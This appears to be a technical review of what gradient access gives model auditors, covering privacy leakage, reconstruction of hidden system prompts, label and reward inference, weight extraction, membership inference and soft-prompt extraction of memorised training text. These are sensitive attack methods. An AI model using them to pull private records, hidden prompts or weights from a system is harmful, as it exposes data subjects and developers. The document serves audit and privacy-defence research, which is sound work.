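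2. For any fixed $W$, the record $T$ varies only with $U$ and $S$, which are unrelated to $D$. Hence $I(D; T \mid W) = 0$.
3. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(D; T) \;\le\; I(D; T, W) = I(D; W) + I(D; T \mid W) = I(D; W)$$

The number of queries doesn't appear in the proof, so the same limit applies to a million gradients as to one. $D$ can also stand for a single record, or for whether a particular record was in the training set. If the auditor already knows something about the data, every term becomes conditional on that knowledge, and the inequality limits what the auditor can learn beyond it.

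Some deployed systems violate the condition that the data affect the answers only through the weights. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) examines filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. Such a filter checks the model's output against the training set, so a blocked answer is evidence that the text was in that set. The researchers used this to work out the cutoff date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model, and the method works even for keys that the model did not memorise. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can also leak training data. Developers build them from the statistics of the training text, so a rare word from that text may end up in the vocabulary.

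The proof still works if $W$ includes every component that depends on the training data, but the limit may then be useless. If a filter stores the training text, $W$ contains the whole training set, and the inequality no longer limits leakage. A developer can keep the original guarantee by connecting the gradient interface to the bare model, without the product's filters. This could also help the audit, since Casper and colleagues complain that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's filters separately.

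Some leaks that involve a system component still satisfy the condition. Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked deduplication, the removal of repeated examples before training. Their attacker plants near-copies of a target record in the training data, then checks whether the finished model learned from them. If it did not, the filter probably removed them because the target was also in the data. The attacker gets this evidence through the weights, so the inequality covers it, provided the planted records count as prior knowledge.

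### How much reassurance the limits give

The weights depend on private data, so "no more than the weights reveal" could still be a lot. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per weight of information specific to their training data, as opposed to general patterns in language. The largest model in that study had 1.5 billion weights, which would give it a capacity of 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. On large datasets, this memorisation declined as the models began to generalise. Most individual records in a very large training set therefore probably leave little trace, but that doesn't protect someone whose record the model did memorise.

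However, this objection applies to any access that involves running the model, including an ordinary chat, so it gives no reason to expect gradient inversion to work on an auditor's gradients. Reconstructing training data from finished weights requires a different method, because the weights do not include the gradient of any single record.

A harder objection is that mutual information ignores how much computation is needed to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In the standard theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. By the data-processing inequality, decryption adds no information, yet the interceptor can't use the messages without it. *From Entropy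 to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism. One of its examples is the pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one.

Gradients might similarly turn information that is buried in the weights into something usable. To measure usable information, Xu and colleagues consider an observer who can run only a limited set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods. For a secret $Y$ and evidence $X$, they define

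$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability method $f$ assigns to the true secret given the evidence. The first quantity is the lowest average penalty any available method can achieve, and the second is how much the evidence lowers that penalty. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation.

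For an auditor who has the weights, gradients on chosen inputs still add nothing, even by this measure. Computing such a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which the auditor's software performs at every step of fine-tuning. Write $t(W)$ for the gradients, and suppose the auditor can compute them and then run any method in $\mathcal{V}$ on the result, so that the combination is also in $\mathcal{V}$. Every prediction that the auditor could make from $t(W)$ is then one that the auditor could make from $W$, and therefore

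$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(W) \to Y) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(W \to Y)$$

This deduction fails only if the auditor can't run the backward passes, for example because the model is too large for the auditor's machines. The developer's computing power would then help.

The objection holds for an auditor without the weights, who cannot compute $t(W)$ independently. The data-processing inequality compares gradients only with the weights, not with ordinary outputs. A parameter gradient has one entry per weight, while a chat answer has at most a few thousand tokens, so gradients could bring the auditor to the inequality's limit in far fewer queries. The inequality alone therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who keeps the weights secret partly to protect the training data.

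### A hidden system prompt

The third premise fails when the computation includes data that the auditor has not seen. A common example is the system prompt, instructions that a developer places before the user's text. If the interface adds a system prompt without showing it, the gradient depends on that hidden text as well as the auditor's own.

The span test on transformers could expose the hidden part, because the vectors for the hidden tokens also contribute to the gradient. These tokens affect the loss even if it scores only the auditor's text, because the model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. *DAGER* mostly used a loss with a single label for each text, and its attack still recovered the individual tokens. An auditor could therefore reconstruct the system prompt from left to right, starting with its first token. This is a deduction from the theorem in *DAGER*, whose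 experiments did not include hidden prompts.

The usual token limit applies to the hidden prompt and the auditor's text together, so the test would fail on LLaMA-2 7B if the system prompt had 5,000 tokens. The auditor also needs to compute the vectors for candidate tokens, from the weights or through a sufficiently flexible interface. An interface that returns only input gradients, and only for the auditor's own tokens, doesn't provide the span.

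Withholding gradients would not keep the prompt secret, though. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered hidden prompts from the model's next-token probabilities over several steps of generation. Their method recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts exactly as earlier methods did (60% instead of 17% in one case), and it also performed well on system messages. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and gives a procedure for reconstructing the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying each possible token at one position after another. Grey-box access provides both probabilities and activations. The hidden prompt is a set of instructions, however, and contains no training example unless the developer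 put one there.

### Labels and rewards from the developer

In some audits, the auditor might supply the inputs while the developer supplies the right answers, which the gradient would then reveal. For example, a lender could hold the repayment history of applicants whose profiles the auditor submits.

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, proved that the gradient from a single example reveals its true label when a classifier uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. If the model gives category $i$ the probability $p_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that category's score is $p_i - 1$ for the true label and $p_i$ for every other category, so only the true label has a negative derivative. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third category is correct, the derivatives are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. The gradient of the last layer's weights preserves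 this difference in sign.

On three image datasets, Zhao and colleagues' rule identified every label correctly, while the original gradient matching was right 79 to 90% of the time. The rule requires a separate gradient for each example, which an auditor can get by submitting one input at a time. An auditor who also has the weights can find the label without the rule by computing the gradient for each possible label and checking which one matches.

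Split learning comes closer to this kind of audit than ordinary federated learning does. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a setup in which one company has the inputs and the early layers of a model, and another has the labels and the later layers. The first might be a media platform that knows what its users viewed, and the second an advertiser that knows who bought the product. The platform sends the advertiser the output of its layers. The advertiser returns the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, which is an input gradient for the advertiser's part of the model. The platform never sees the advertiser's weights.

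Li and colleagues found two ways for the platform to identify the buyers. The model is usually less confident about buyers, so their gradients tend to be larger. On an advertising dataset, gradient size alone gave a score above 0.9, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The direction of the gradient gave a score of 1, because the gradients of buyers and non-buyers point in broadly opposite directions. In that test, the attacker had one buyer's gradient as a reference, but an attacker without it could rely on buyers normally being the minority.

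An input gradient is enough to expose a private label, even when the auditor supplied the input, because the loss depends on the label. A developer can avoid this leak by returning the derivative of the model's output instead. That derivative does not depend on the label, and it is all that many attribution methods need.

Private rewards raise a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a numerical reward for each action it takes. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attacked gradients from a network $Q$ that estimates future reward, trained with the loss

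$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s, a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{-}(s', a')\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next situation. $Q^{-}$ is a second copy of the network, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Different combinations of $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ can produce the same gradient, so an outsider may recover the wrong combination. He and Anle narrowed the possibilities using prior knowledge, including the plausible range of rewards and a model of how situations follow one another.

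An auditor who chose $s$, $a$ and $s'$ and knows both networks would not face that ambiguity. Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is 5, its derivative with respect to some weight is 2, and the observed gradient for that weight is −2. The error is then −1, so the target in square brackets is 6. If the best value in the next situation is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward must be $6 - 4.5 = 1.5$. The auditor learns one reward per query this way, but not the developer's rule for assigning rewards.

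### Gradients mixed with other users' data

An interface might process several users' requests together and return the sum or average of their parameter gradients. An auditor who can compute the gradient on their own input could subtract its contribution. The remainder would be a gradient on other users' data, which the auditor could try to invert.

The peeling attack on images uses the same subtraction. The server in that attack had to recover a first input before it could subtract anything, while the auditor already has one.

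Subtraction is also known to expose a client's contribution in some cases under secure aggregation, a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of its clients' gradients without seeing any single one. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) explains that inversion is harder when the server has only the sum. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) applies the idea to industrial plants and notes that if all the plants but one pool their information, they can find the last plant's contribution by subtraction. If two plants stay out of the pool, the others learn only the sum of those two plants' values.

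That protection is much weaker for gradients. The sum of two users' gradients is equivalent to the gradient of a slightly larger batch, and *DAGER* recovered batches of up to 128 sentences. Adding one user's gradient to those of a few others would therefore not protect short texts.

A participant can also learn about other people's data without reconstructing it. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant in joint training could use the shared updates to tell whether the others' data included a particular record, such as a specific location, and when a certain person first appeared in the photos used to train a gender classifier. Zhu and colleagues noted that when participants exchange gradients without a central server, any of them can attack its neighbours. An auditor whose requests share a batch with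 other people's would be in a similar position.

A developer can prevent this by computing the auditor's parameter gradients in a separate batch. Input gradients normally don't have this problem, because each input has its own gradient.

### Gradients on the developer's own records

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer and the auditor wants to know which training documents contributed to it. The auditor could compare the gradient of the answer with the gradients of individual documents. If the developer gives the auditor gradients computed on private documents, the developer is in the position of a federated-learning client and the auditor in that of the server. The limits proved above no longer apply, because the developer's responses now depend on $D$ directly.

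This arrangement is in some ways easier to attack than federated learning, since each gradient comes from a single record. At a fully connected first layer, the division that recovers the input uses only the gradient, so the auditor would not need the weights. For text, Zhu and colleagues point out that the embedding layer's gradient covers only words that occurred in the data, which reveals the words but not their order.

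Images are somewhat harder to reconstruct once the model has finished training. Balunović and colleagues found models especially vulnerable early in training, and experiments by Du and colleagues on deeper image networks agree. Text lacks this protection because the span test does not depend on the stage of training.

It is safer for the developer to compare the two gradients and return a score, such as their dot product. Each score gives one linear equation in the private gradient's entries, so an auditor who can choose the other gradient could recover the private one by requesting enough scores. In the two-weight model, scores against $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would be enough to recover the private gradient $(6, 2)$. Recovering the full gradient of a large model would take vastly more queries, though fewer might be enough if the auditor needs only part of it. The developer should therefore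 limit how many scores the auditor can request for each record.

### The auditor's secret test items

Auditors also have information to protect, especially their test questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The developer can already read any questions the auditor enters into the developer's interface.

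Inversion applies when the auditor runs a private copy of the model and shares gradients from it, perhaps to help the developer repair a flaw. The developer then knows the weights and receives a gradient on data that someone else chose, just as in federated learning. The batch may contain only a single question, which the span test could easily recover.

The same risk applies if the auditor takes one plain training step on secret questions and returns the new weights, because the gradient can be computed from the change in weights. If the model's weights are public, anyone who obtains the gradient could attempt the attack. Feng and colleagues' threat model includes both the server and an eavesdropper on the connection.

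Defences designed for federated clients may not suit an auditor. Zhu and colleagues stopped their own attack by pruning more than 20% of the gradient, but Feng and colleagues report that newer attacks on text often overcome both noise and pruning. Another defence, Soteria, alters the gradient of one layer. Balunović and colleagues defeated it by ignoring that layer and reconstructing the image from the gradients of the other layers.

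Feng and colleagues propose replacing the tokens, before computing the gradient, with ones that have similar embeddings but different meanings. The strongest attacks then recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens. Models trained on the altered text performed about as well as models trained on the original, so the method suits a client who wants to train a model. An auditor who used it would be sharing the gradient of a different question, which might not trigger the flaw.

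Sharing an input gradient instead would reveal fewer numbers, but they also depend on the question, so a developer with the weights could test guesses about the question against them. An auditor who wants to reuse a question should keep all of its gradients private and give the developer a separate example of the same flaw.

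## What gradients on chosen inputs do reveal

Gradients on an auditor's own inputs can still reveal the weights, help show whether a record the auditor already holds was in the training data, and guide a search for text the model memorised. Only this search can produce private text the auditor did not have, and it works without a target gradient.

### The model's weights

A single input gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. In the two-weight model, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is $(2, -1)$ for every input, and these are the weights. If the interface returns the derivative of the loss instead, the auditor gets $(4, -2)$ and divides by the error, 2, to recover the weights.

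*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows that this also works for a linear classifier that converts its sum into a probability. For a classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the auditor needs one gradient and one output, instead of 784 outputs alone.

They then extended the idea to a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons:

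$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Here $A_i$ is the list of input weights of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its output weight. Neuron $i$ adds $w_iA_i$ to the input gradient only when it fires. The gradient therefore stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a neuron switches on or off, and then it jumps by that neuron's $\pm w_iA_i$.

For example, let $f(x) = \max(3x_1 + 4x_2, 0) - 2\max(x_1, 0)$. At the input $(-2, 1)$ neither neuron fires, and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. At $(-1, 1)$ the first neuron fires, and the gradient is $(3, 4)$. At $(1, 1)$ both fire, and the gradient is $(1, 4)$. The jumps are $(3, 4)$ and $(-2, 0)$, which are each neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weight.

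The full method has four steps:

1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs. Each neuron switches exactly once along it.
2. Compare the gradients at the two ends and the middle of a segment of the line. If two of them differ, a neuron switches between those points. Keep halving the segment until it is so short that it almost certainly contains only one switch.
3. Record the jump in the gradient, and repeat until all $h$ neurons have been found.
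4. Ask for $2h$ outputs and solve a set of linear equations to find out on which side of its boundary each neuron fires, which the jumps do not show.

The halving takes on the order of $\log h$ gradients per neuron, so the total is on the order of $h \log h$. The proof requires the lists $A_i$ to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more neurons than inputs.

The number of inputs, $d$, does not appear in that total because each gradient contains $d$ numbers, while an output is a single number. The network has roughly $dh$ weights, so an attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of $dh$ outputs. This attacker can estimate a gradient by slightly changing each of the $d$ inputs in turn and measuring the change in the output. Milli and colleagues prove that their method still works with these estimates, using about $d$ times as many queries. Gradients therefore reduce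 the number of queries needed to copy this kind of network, but they are not required.

Parameter gradients also reveal this network's weights. The derivative of the output with respect to $w_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative with respect to $A_i$ is $w_i x$ whenever the neuron fires. An auditor could query $d$ linearly independent inputs and their negatives. Each neuron fires on one input of each pair, unless its weighted input sum is exactly zero, so these $2d$ queries are enough to solve for every weight, however many neurons there are.

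Milli and colleagues also experimented on deeper networks, where their proof does not apply. They trained one copy of the target model to match both its outputs and its input gradients, and another to match its outputs alone. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, reaching 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries.

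The saving was much smaller for larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of only about 10, although a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. When Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little. These experiments measured the copy's accuracy, which can be high even if its weights differ from the target's.

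Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy versions of the input, and found that it made practically no difference to the attack. The attack also worked without realistic images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 output queries produced one with 71%.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*. They conclude that an interface can offer gradients with "near-white-box learning value" even when the weights are hidden. In one later attack they describe, the attacker had no images and used a generator to make the queries. With gradients, the attack reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a similar attack without gradients.

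### Weight recovery from large transformers

Known attacks on transformers recover single components or very small models. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights, but partial recovery as possible. For comparison, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) mentions the extraction of a ReLU network with 1.2 million weights.

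The most practical result needs no gradients. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial language models through their ordinary interfaces. That layer turns a vector whose length is the model's width into a much longer list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The score lists therefore lie in a space whose dimension is at most the model's width. An attacker who collects enough of them can work out the width and then the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates.

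*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a single attention head of width $d$ from about $d^2$ outputs. It also proves that with several heads, different weights can produce identical outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) handles this ambiguity by merging heads that always attend to the same tokens. For $H$ heads, the method needs $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ outputs, which would be about 2.1 billion for one layer with 32 heads and LLaMA-2 7B's width of 4,096. The attacker also has to feed the layer arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens.

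Feed-forward blocks, which hold many of a transformer's weights, are also vulnerable if the attacker can query them separately. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked such blocks in small image transformers. They used 8,193 outputs to estimate second derivatives, then used these to recover the directions of the first-layer weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. At a width of 4,096, the same procedure would need about 34 million outputs for each point where the attacker estimates the derivatives. Input gradients would reduce that number, because the difference between the gradients at two nearby inputs gives a whole row of second derivatives.

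These attacks are hard because the attacker sees so little. An auditor whose interface also returns activations has a much easier task. The auditor can solve for a linear layer's weight matrix from the activations on both sides of the layer. This takes as many linearly independent token vectors as the layer has input dimensions, or 4,096 for an attention layer in LLaMA-2 7B. Gradients on both sides would work too, since the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix. A determined auditor with unrestricted access to the model's interior can therefore recover the weights.

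Weight recovery threatens a developer's trade secrets more directly than anyone's privacy, because it yields the weights or a working copy of the model rather than training records. The auditor must know the architecture and be able to choose inputs freely but, unlike in gradient inversion, doesn't need a gradient from someone else's data. Auditors who already have the weights gain nothing from recovering them, while those who don't could then try any attack that works on finished weights.

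### Whether a record was in the training data

Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the set has learned that person's diagnosis.

Gradients contain evidence of membership because training reduces the error on the examples it uses. In the two-weight model, each step on the input $(3, 1)$ halves the error, so the parameter gradient shrinks from $(6, 2)$ to $(3, 1)$, then $(1.5, 0.5)$, and eventually almost to zero. The weights settle at $(1.4, -1.2)$. At these weights, a new input $(1, 2)$ with label 1 has an error of −2 and a gradient of $(-2, -4)$. An auditor who compared the two gradients could guess which example the model had trained on.

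The difference in gradient size between training text and other text is much smaller in a large model trained on each text only once or a few times. An easy sentence can also have a small gradient even if the model was never trained on it. Many tests therefore calibrate against examples that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data.

In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data are public. They measured the size of the gradient at each layer and used these measurements to train a classifier on 10,000 texts from Pythia's training set (members) and 10,000 from outside it (non-members). On the model with 1 billion weights, the classifier identified 22% of members while wrongly flagging 0.5% of non-members. At the same false-positive rate, a test based only on the loss identified 0.25%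 of members, which is worse than guessing.

Wang and colleagues also built a version for attackers who can't request gradients. They used the attack on commercial models described above to recover the last layer from the model's output scores, then calculated that layer's gradient themselves. This version was less accurate but still beat the earlier tests that did not use gradients.

### GradAudit

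Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, developed a test called GradAudit for models that process both images and text. It uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size:

1. Compute parameter gradients in the last three layers for a set of reference examples, some from the training data and some not.
2. Cut each layer's gradient, which is a matrix, into rows and columns, and average each slice over the known training examples.
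3. Keep only the slices in which known training examples resemble this average clearly more than the other examples do.
4. Compute the gradient of the record in question, measure how closely it resembles the average on the remaining slices, and report a member if the similarity is above a threshold.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues tested GradAudit on seven combinations of model and dataset, each with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The table shows its AUROC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score about 50%. It also shows the share of members found when the test wrongly flags 5% of non-members, and the best AUROC among ten other methods. The two Qwen2-VL rows are for fine-tuning data and the rest are for pretraining data.

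| Model | Members from | Non-members from | AUROC | Members found | Best other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | PMC-OA | ROCO | 66.5% | 23.8% | 60.9% |
| PubmedCLIP | ROCO | ROCO | 81.0% | 26.3% | 61.6% |
| BLIP-ITM | COCO | COCO | 87.2% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-Med | PMC-OA | ROCO | 66.1% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | COCO | COCO | 63.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | MedTrinity | MedTrinity | 80.1% | 14.5% | 77.8% |
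| Qwen2-VL | FashionGen | FashionGen | 92.7% | 66.8% | 90.9% |

GradAudit had the highest AUROC every time, but its lead was large only for the models PubmedCLIP, BLIP-ITM and MiniGPT-v2. On FashionGen, a set of fashion photographs with descriptions, the loss alone scored 90.9%, so gradients added little. On the medical set MedTrinity, the size of the gradient did nearly as well as GradAudit.

The mean AUROC was 86% for fine-tuning data and 73% for pretraining data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, since a model sees its fine-tuning examples last. The fine-tuning sets were also small, at 1,000 examples each.

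For fine-tuned models, an auditor may not need gradients. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 1,000 texts and divided each text's loss under the fine-tuned model by its loss under the original. This ratio separated members from non-members almost perfectly after a single pass through the data. The GradAudit comparison did not include this ratio among its ten alternatives, so it may overstate the value of gradients where the original model is public.

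Even GradAudit's best result would not justify claiming that a particular record was in the training data. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test would flag 495 of the 9,900 non-members. It would also flag 67 of the 100 members at the FashionGen rate, or 13 or 14 at the LLaVA-Med rate. Most flagged records would be false alarms in both cases. The test is more useful when the auditor has a collection that is either entirely in the training data or entirely absent from it, because weak evidence from many records adds up.

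The auditor also needs reference examples already known to be in or out of the training data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues normally used 200, and the AUROC on MedTrinity fell from 80% to 73% when they used 100. They suggest taking examples from public collections that many developers train on, such as Wikipedia. That may not help with a private fine-tuning set, for which the auditor would probably need confirmed examples from the developer.

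### The choice of non-members

A membership test can score well by detecting some other difference between members and non-members. If the members are old photographs and the non-members are new ones, a test that recognises newer photographs will appear to detect membership.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem can be. They examined a benchmark whose non-members were photographs from after the model's training. A simple classifier trained on the images, without using the model, reached an AUROC of 94.9%. They then built a benchmark of 6,000 images with closely matched members and non-members, and existing tests fell to roughly chance. *FiMMIA* (2025) likewise found that classifiers with no information from the target model beat the best known attacks on most benchmarks that combine images and text.

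This criticism applies most clearly to the BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med results, where members and non-members came from different datasets. GradAudit is especially vulnerable because it could learn from its reference examples to recognise the dataset. But those two results are among its weakest, and its highest scores come from tests where both groups came from the same dataset, so dataset differences can't easily explain them. Miyamoto and colleagues tested methods that use output scores, so they did not show that gradient tests also fail on matched data.

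Zhu, Tang and colleagues also tested whether GradAudit detects pairs or only familiar images and captions. They shuffled captions among BLIP-ITM's training images, so the model had trained on every image and caption, but not in those pairs. GradAudit separated the real pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUROC of 85.5%. The mismatch between image and caption could account for some of this, even in a model that had never trained on the image. However, GradAudit scored only 61% at separating unseen examples from shuffled pairs, so most of the difference probably comes from training.

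Their case study on Studio Ghibli films is less convincing. They estimated that 91% of 810 captioned film frames were in LLaVA-Med's training data, but they had no confirmed non-members, so they made substitutes by pairing images with the wrong captions. They also had no known answer to check the estimate against.

Unlike gradient inversion, which produces the record, membership inference requires the auditor to have the complete record in advance. It gives only a score for how likely the record is to have been in the training data. Anyone with the weights can run the test without help. An auditor who has only an interface can't run GradAudit if parameter gradients are withheld, but can still run tests based on the loss or the output scores.

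### Text that the model memorised

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word. The standard way to find such text is a prefix attack, in which the attacker prompts the model with the beginning of a training document and checks whether it continues the document correctly. An auditor with access to gradients can also use them to search for a prompt that makes the model more likely to repeat memorised text.

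The usual method trains a soft prompt, a short series of embeddings placed before the text. These embeddings don't have to match real tokens, so the auditor can adjust them smoothly. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) starts with training texts that the attacker already has and splits each into a beginning and an ending. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and uses input gradients to adjust the soft prompt until the model is more likely to produce the right endings. The attacker then places the same soft prompt before the beginnings of other documents whose endings are unknown.

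Testing on other documents is essential, because the soft prompt itself can store text. Twenty embeddings in a model of width 4,096 contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, which may be enough to make the model produce a sentence that was not in its training data. If the auditor optimises a prompt for one known sentence and the model then produces it, this is weak evidence that the model memorised the sentence, and the auditor learns nothing new.

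*CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2025) tested a more elaborate version on separate documents. Given the first 50 tokens, its best attack reproduced the next 50 exactly in 65.2% of cases on GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) and 51.7% on a Pythia model (1.4 billion weights). Much of the success came from the basic method, since a soft prompt trained with the ordinary language-model loss already achieved 61.2% on GPT-Neo. The paper also reports that the 2023 attack found more than its baselines. Gradients therefore seem to help on models of this size, which are tiny by current standards.

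An attacker can extract some training data from a larger model without using gradients. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three open models, including OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights, and checked every output against the full training data. Prefix attacks produced an exact copy of at least 50 tokens in 0.14 to 0.52% of outputs, compared with at most 0.03% when the prompts were ordinary sentences.

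The models often revealed as much without a prompt as they did under a prefix attack. For OLMo 3, the score for near-verbatim copying was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 with prefixes. Most of what the models repeated without a prompt was harmless text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and templates. Barmina and colleagues did not test soft prompts, and their measures differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not show how much gradients would add on a model like OLMo 3.

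Plain prompting is much more effective against fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on 1,000 texts. For each of 500 samples, they entered the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations, and picked the one with the best loss ratio between the fine-tuned and original models. After one pass of training, this almost never recovered the true text. After three passes, it recovered 47 to 62% of the continuations exactly, and after four, 80 to 90%, which leaves little for gradients to add. A developer who fine-tuned a model for several passes on private records therefore can't make it safe by blocking gradients while still offering outputs and losses.

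Gradients may also help an auditor recognise memorised text among many outputs. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on gradient sizes to tell the true continuation of a training text from 20 machine-written alternatives. It chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 15 to 22% for their ordinary membership classifiers. But because only the alternatives were machine-written, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise the model's own style. The researchers also supplied the true continuation themselves, so the test does not show that the model would have generated it.

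Extracting memorised text, like gradient inversion, can produce private text that the attacker did not have. However, the auditor can recover only what the model memorised, not the contents of a chosen training batch. Prefix attacks require the beginning of a document, and soft prompts also require some known training texts. An auditor who has the weights can run all of these searches without the developer's help. Without the weights, the auditor can still use ordinary prompts, but soft prompts require an interface that accepts embeddings as input and returns input gradients.

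## Per-batch training gradients given to an auditor

Some audits examine the training run as well as the finished model. An auditor might want to confirm that the developer used only the data it declared, or that a promised privacy protection worked. If the developer hands over logged training gradients, the auditor has gradients computed on someone else's private data, so gradient inversion applies in its original form.

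Most developers would have to create such a log specially, though one with a checkpointing system like Yao and colleagues' would already have it.

### The auditor as a passive server

The log entry for step $t$ contains the per-batch gradient $g_t$ and the weights $w_t$ at which the software computed it. A federated-learning server has the same pair after a round of FedSGD. The auditor resembles a passive server, because training is over and nobody can alter the weights to make the gradients leak more. If the log omits the weights, the auditor can often rebuild them by applying each gradient in turn to the initial weights.

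The auditor's task is harder than a federated server's because a log normally contains the gradient averaged over the whole batch, whereas a server often receives each client's gradient before averaging. But a log covers many steps, and if the developer trained on the same records several times, the auditor can combine several gradients for each record.

In the two-weight model, for example, the gradient $(6, 2)$ at weights $(2, -1)$ could have come from the true example, input $(3, 1)$ with label 3, or from $(6, 2)$ with label 9. After a training step on the true example, the weights are $(1.7, -1.1)$ and the next gradient is $(3, 1)$. The false candidate would have given $(-6, -2)$, so the auditor can reject it. The two gradients together leave only the true example and its mirror image, $(-3, -1)$ with label −3. If the inputs are pixel values, which can't be negative, only the true example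 remains.

### The whole history compared with the final weights

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) compares an attacker who has only the final weights with one who has every gradient from the run. Hayes and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits and the last layer of a larger, pretrained network on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each run took 100 steps, all using the whole training set. Each attacker knew all the training images except one and tried to reconstruct the missing image. Hayes and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 target images from each dataset.

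The runs used differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. A number called $\varepsilon$ measures how much the results can reveal about any one example. Strong protection requires a small $\varepsilon$ and a lot of noise, and a very large $\varepsilon$ gives almost no protection.

To attack the final weights, Hayes and colleagues trained 40,000 copies of the model, each on the known images plus a different substitute for the missing one. They then trained a second network to reconstruct the substitute from a copy's weights, and applied it to the real model's weights.

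The gradient attack needed no copies. The attacker computed the known images' gradients at each step and subtracted them from the logged total, which left a remainder $r_t$ containing only the missing image's gradient and the noise. Starting from random pixels, the attacker then searched for the image $z$ that minimised

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \Big( -\langle c_t(z),\, r_t \rangle + \lVert c_t(z) - r_t \rVert_1 \Big)$$

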